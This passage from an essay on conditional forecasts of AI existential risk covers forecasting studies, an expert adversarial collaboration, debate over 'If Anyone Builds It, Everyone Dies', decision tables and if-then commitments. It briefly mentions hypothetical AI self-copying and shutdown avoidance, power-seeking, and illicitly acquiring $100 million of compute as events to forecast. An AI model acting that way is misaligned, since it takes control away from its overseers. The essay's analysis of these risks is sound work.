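McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, with a p-value of 0.025. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of their 13 questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten of the platforms' questions.

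The ninefold gain is less impressive in absolute terms. The best question in the comparison, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, was worth 6.3% as much as an oracle. The best platform question was worth 0.28%. People on those platforms choose questions because they find them interesting, rarely because the answers bear on extinction, so the platform questions were easy to outscore. The scores depend on eight people's guesses about how they would react to events that haven't happened, and the biosecurity studies show how hard such guesses are to interpret. The researchers suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters update as they expected.

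Small changes to a question can reverse whether its condition raises or lowers the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened. This surprised a reader of the institute's summary, since such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a strong reaction. In another project, a group that included many of the same experts lowered their estimates of the risk when the question was about incidents that kill large numbers of people.

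### Tests that could settle a disagreement

That other project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median skeptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

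The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The institute points out that this is partly inevitable, because people who knew of a single question likely to bring them together would already disagree less.

One of the strongest tests was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress went by without one. But the two groups mostly found different questions informative. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about whether alignment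 research was succeeding, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways.

Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong test for either group, so watching capability trends is unlikely to settle their disagreement. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. If every catastrophe requires AI that powerful, their medians imply a risk of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group if it is built. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about P(Y|X), the probability of catastrophe given AI that powerful.

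The concerned group and the skeptics also expect events to unfold at very different speeds. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A skeptic who thinks the dangerous period is centuries away won't be very surprised by anything that fails to happen before 2030.

Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can see which group made better short-term forecasts. That result won't settle how far people should trust the more accurate group's forecasts about 2100. Waiting for the outcome itself would settle even less. If the century ends without an existential catastrophe, that outcome will favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1, because they gave it a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%.

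## Answering a conditional claim and reporting one

Waiting until 2030 or 2040 will settle few arguments about AI catastrophe, and people have to decide what to believe and do before then. When someone estimates the risk at 30% if the capability trend continues, many of the usual objections give no reason to change that estimate.

### Which number an objection changes

Suppose Maya and Jon both think our forecaster is too pessimistic. Maya gives the trend only a 10% chance of continuing to 2030. Jon agrees with the forecaster about the trend but trusts governments more. If the trend continues, he is 90% confident that the United States and China will both have laws allowing a regulator to block dangerous models, while the forecaster is only 40% confident.

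| | Forecaster | Maya | Jon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(X) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| P(Y given X) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| P(Y given not-X) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| P(Y) | 0.17 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

Maya and Jon have the same overall estimate, but only Jon disputes the forecaster's claim. If in 2030 they learn only that the trend has continued, Maya should raise her estimate to 30% and Jon should raise his to 9%. Explaining to Maya again why advanced AI is dangerous is pointless, because she already agrees.

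Believing that the trend will stop can also change P(Y|X), depending on the reason. The forecaster's 30% is a weighted average of 60% if AI reaches the 2030 threshold years early and about 23% if it doesn't. If Maya's reason is that governments would halt AI progress if it were that fast, the trend continues only in the slower futures, and P(Y|X) falls to about 23%.

"That would not be a catastrophe" is an objection to the definition of Y. Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that kills most people within ten years. A critic who counts only mass death as a catastrophe could lower the 22% to 11% while accepting all of Christiano's predictions. Disputes like this are easy to miss because people use the terms carelessly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that Yoshua Bengio appears to use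 "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article, and that critics of the whole subject do much the same.

Some objections don't affect any of these numbers. Swoboda and colleagues also examine one such objection, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Even if it does distract them, the risk could still be 30%. They doubt that it does, partly because they found no evidence that such talk caused the rise in AI hype and investment. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

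Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of AI and both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk email, a reason for a low P(Y|X). One podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but the result suggests that most of this dispute is about P(X) and P(Y|X), not about what counts as a catastrophe.

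### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim that gives no date and only part of its condition. "It" is superintelligence. The full thesis, quoted in a Lawfare review, covers only superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like the present understanding of AI. If anyone builds that, Yudkowsky and Soares write, everyone on Earth "will die". Because they write "will" rather than "may", their P(Y|X) must be close to 1.

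Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, can agree with the title. So can someone who expects governments to ban it, which is what the authors want. To disagree with the title, a critic has to argue that people might build superintelligence and survive.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is sympathetic to the book's full thesis but rejects the unqualified claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and objects that the book switches between the two. He argues that by the time anyone builds superintelligence, the world may have had fairly powerful AI for years, and researchers may have much more experience of controlling it.

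Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader is 95% confident that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's, but only 20% confident if both have changed a lot by then. If the reader gives a 30% chance that little will have changed, the probability for the bare title is:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.425

An author could bring this reader close to 95% by arguing that little will have changed, which raises the 30%, or that the changes won't help, which raises the 20%. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second claim and say almost nothing in their book to defend it.

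Other reviewers also accept much of the argument but reject its certainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, accepts the thesis with its conditions spelled out, but would add "probably" before "dies". According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, safety researchers broadly expect AI to match or exceed human intelligence soon if progress continues, but many of them don't share the authors' outlook.

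The mathematician Timothy Gowers once had a more basic objection to P(Y|X). In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his arguments from that time as the kind that first come to mind and already have standard answers. He is still too uncertain to defend a position of his own.

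The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) raised a different kind of doubt: Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The review also said that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The earlier prediction is a reason to trust him less, but it isn't evidence about what superintelligence would do.

The title implies near certainty, so a critic can refute it by showing that P(Y|X) is 60%, even though building superintelligence would then still be more likely than not to kill everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book critically, puts the risk of an AI takeover at around 1% to 40% and calls that high.

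Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to the review in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought MacAskill's optimism depended on several premises, and that it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them were true. That would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin, and Bensinger wrote that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Strictly, the 10% is the chance that at least one premise is false. If humanity survived in half of those cases, the risk would be 5%, which is still far too high for a plane.

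MacAskill answered that a 10% chance of ruin isn't what the book argues for. He is right, and a reviewer can fairly judge a book by its main claim. But readers who see the title refuted may conclude that there is little to worry about, which MacAskill doesn't believe. A critic can prevent this by giving their own P(Y|X).

### The case against giving a number

Some critics think nobody should use such numbers in policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic:

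- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened.
- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
- **A track record.** Someone who predicts elections well hasn't shown that they can predict extinction.

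Without any of these, they argue, the numbers are guesses that vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster with a good record can still habitually exaggerate rare risks. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

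Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, and that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough to detect the habit under either rule. Researchers would still have to show that skill on those questions carries over to questions about extinction.

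Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives another reason, the optimizer's curse. If people rank many causes by estimates that contain random errors, the causes at the top are likely to be overestimated, since upward errors helped put them there.

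For Narayanan and Kapoor, this matters most when a government uses the numbers to restrict what people can do, because the government owes them reasons they could accept. They want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind every forecast, not to stop publishing. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record. Their argument is therefore much stronger against P(Y|X) than against P(X), if X is a well-defined milestone.

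Other writers made similar complaints after Hubinger published his figure of more than 10% in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people will take such a figure from a senior researcher as an expert estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, warned that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

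### What Narayanan and Kapoor argue now

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without being a separate, superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think slower changes in people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They want a broad range of defenses and consider society's resilience the most neglected of these.

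They would probably give a fairly high P(X) in the running example, since they expect fast progress. Their emphasis on resilience and slow change supports a lower P(Y|X), though they don't put it that way. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, which fits their earlier preference for milestones. In 2024 they told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They now write that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they still oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake.

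### Do unprecedented catastrophes have a probability?

The 2026 post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a more technical argument. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches lead to roughly the same figure, given the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations make everyone's estimates converge. The post argues that AI catastrophe has no canonical probability, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

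Suppose one theory of advanced AI implies a 90% risk of catastrophe and another implies 5%. A reader who is 80% confident in the first theory and 20% confident in the second puts the risk at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. A reader who is only 20% confident in the first theory puts it at 22%. Evidence changes their confidence only if it is more likely under one theory than the other. If both theories make the same predictions about everything before the catastrophe happens or doesn't, the readers will stay at 73% and 22% until then, however much they observe.

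News can also push people further apart. If an AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while the other may expect the scare to lead to regulation.

People often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The post argues separately that no finite record can prove such a loss is permanent, because humanity might always recover later, so any workable test will misclassify some futures. The running example avoids this problem because its outcome is a number of deaths before a set date.

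The argument about evidence is harder to answer, but it depends on the theories making nearly the same predictions. But in practice, people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about computer science, economics and politics, and evidence can favor one side on any of these. The adversarial collaboration found questions whose answers the two sides expected to bring them closer, although one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. This suggests that evidence can reduce the disagreement, but slowly.

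The post's own remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether that event should raise or lower everyone's estimate. One of its examples is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources.

### Why publish a number anyway?

A probability can be useful even when it isn't canonical. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for long-run, unique or rare events can help policymakers. These probabilities let people track who has predicted AI progress well, and policymakers can use them alongside scenario planning.

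Vague words don't remove the guesswork either. A minister who hears that a catastrophe is "a real possibility" still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make things worse.

That is a good objection to their policy advice, but it doesn't make anyone's probability estimate reliable. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad criticizes people who assign a small but significant probability to a surprising claim without much new evidence, then argue from the enormous stakes. An author who writes "surely it's at least 1%" should have to explain why it isn't one in a million.

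The best policy is to publish the number with its method and range, and to say that it is a judgment. If the author can't explain the number at all, readers lose little if it isn't published.

### When a decision needs P(X)

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Knowing which probabilities a decision depends on helps to find such policies.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safety measure would cut the risk from 30% to 15% if the trend continues. The measure doesn't affect whether the trend continues. In futures where it does continue, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.15 × 100, or 15 units. The table shows the most anyone should pay for the measure, counting only its benefits in those futures.

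| When the payment is due | P(X) = 0.5 | P(X) = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only if the trend continues | 15 | 15 |
| Now, whatever happens | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Deciding whether to pay for the measure now requires an estimate of P(X), while deciding whether to pay only if the trend continues does not. A rough estimate may be enough. If the measure costs 3 now, it is worth buying whenever P(X) is above 0.2, so someone who gives the trend a 30% chance of continuing and someone who gives it a 90% chance can both support it.

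P(Y|not-X) can matter too. If the measure also halves the 4% risk in futures where the trend stops, it is worth paying up to 8.5 for it now when P(X) is 0.5, and up to 3.3 when P(X) is 0.1. In the second case, more than half of the benefit comes from futures where the trend stops.

The same method works when P(Y|X) is very uncertain. Suppose it could be anywhere from 3% to 60%, and P(X) is 0.5. If we count only the benefit in futures where the trend continues, adopting a measure now that halves the risk is worth between 0.75 and 15. A measure that costs 0.5 is therefore worth adopting across the whole range, and one that costs 20 is not. People need to settle their disagreement about the risk only if the cost is between 0.75 and 15. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice amounts to choosing the cheap measure, and even a rough range of probabilities helps to identify it.

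The expected size of a benefit also depends on whether the benefit is conditional. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This figure is correct if the overall probability falls by 0.1 percentage points. If it falls by that much only when the trend continues, and the probability that the trend continues, P(X), is 0.5, the figure is about four million.

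### If-then commitments

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed that AI companies and governments make "if-then commitments." They would promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that they will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help.

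Several AI companies' safety frameworks draw on this idea, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these frameworks, so anyone relying on a particular threshold should check the current version.

People who disagree about P(X) can often agree on such a commitment, because most of its cost comes only if X happens. Maya, who expects the trend to stop, could promise to pay up to 15 if it continues. Jon could promise only 4.5, because he puts P(Y|X) at 9%. If-then commitments avoid disagreements about whether dangerous capabilities will arrive, but not disagreements about how dangerous they would be.

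They also cost something now, since companies have to build the tests and prepare the safeguards before they need them. Suppose preparation costs 2 now. If the trend continues, the safeguards cost another 8 and prevent an expected loss of 15, for a gain of 7. The plan is worthwhile if 7 × P(X) is more than 2, so P(X) must be above about 0.29. The forecaster would accept this plan and Maya would not.

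The calculation assumes that the company notices when the condition comes true and keeps its promise. If there is only a 50% chance that it will do both, P(X) has to be above 0.57 to justify the preparation, and the forecaster would refuse as well. A company that wants others to rely on its commitment should therefore let outsiders check whether a model has reached the threshold and make the promise hard to drop.

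### A reporting template

This template has a row for each thing a reader needs to know. The entries are for the running example, and all the probabilities are invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Condition (X) | The best publicly released AI model scores at least 212 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 |
| Outcome (Y) | More than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period, with AI as a main cause. A panel named in advance settles disputes |
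| Dates | January 1, 2030, for the condition. Before January 1, 2040, for the outcome |
| P(Y given X) | 30%, for someone who learns that X holds. This isn't an estimate of the effect of making X happen |
| P(X), or a refusal to estimate it | 50% |
| P(Y given not-X) | 4% |
| Resulting P(Y) | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 17% |
| Method | One forecaster's judgment, compared with a premise chain (at least 12%) and a list of survival stories (at most 20%) |
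| Range | 15% to 50% for P(Y given X), 20% to 80% for P(X) and 1% to 10% for P(Y given not-X). Together these allow a P(Y) from about 4% to 42% |
| What would change it | If the US and China both have laws by 2030 that let a regulator block dangerous models, P(Y given X) falls to 5%. If AI reaches 212 years early, it rises to 60% |

An author who has no view on the trend can write "I decline to estimate P(X)" in that row. With the central figures for the two conditional risks, P(Y) is then "between 4% and 30%, depending on P(X)". Leaving the row blank is worse, because readers may take the 30% as the overall risk.

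Dates need their own row because people easily lose them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's figure for "the next decade" correctly, then a few sentences later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Hubinger was writing in 2026, so the 2030 date removes about six of the ten years.

Headlines can lose the condition too. One about Yudkowsky and Soares's book was BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed*. "Once" implies that someone is going to build superintelligence, and the headline leaves out the condition about current techniques. A more accurate version is about as short:

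> If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, two researchers warn

The article could then separately report when the authors expect superintelligence. According to BroBible, they would be surprised if it were more than 20 years away.
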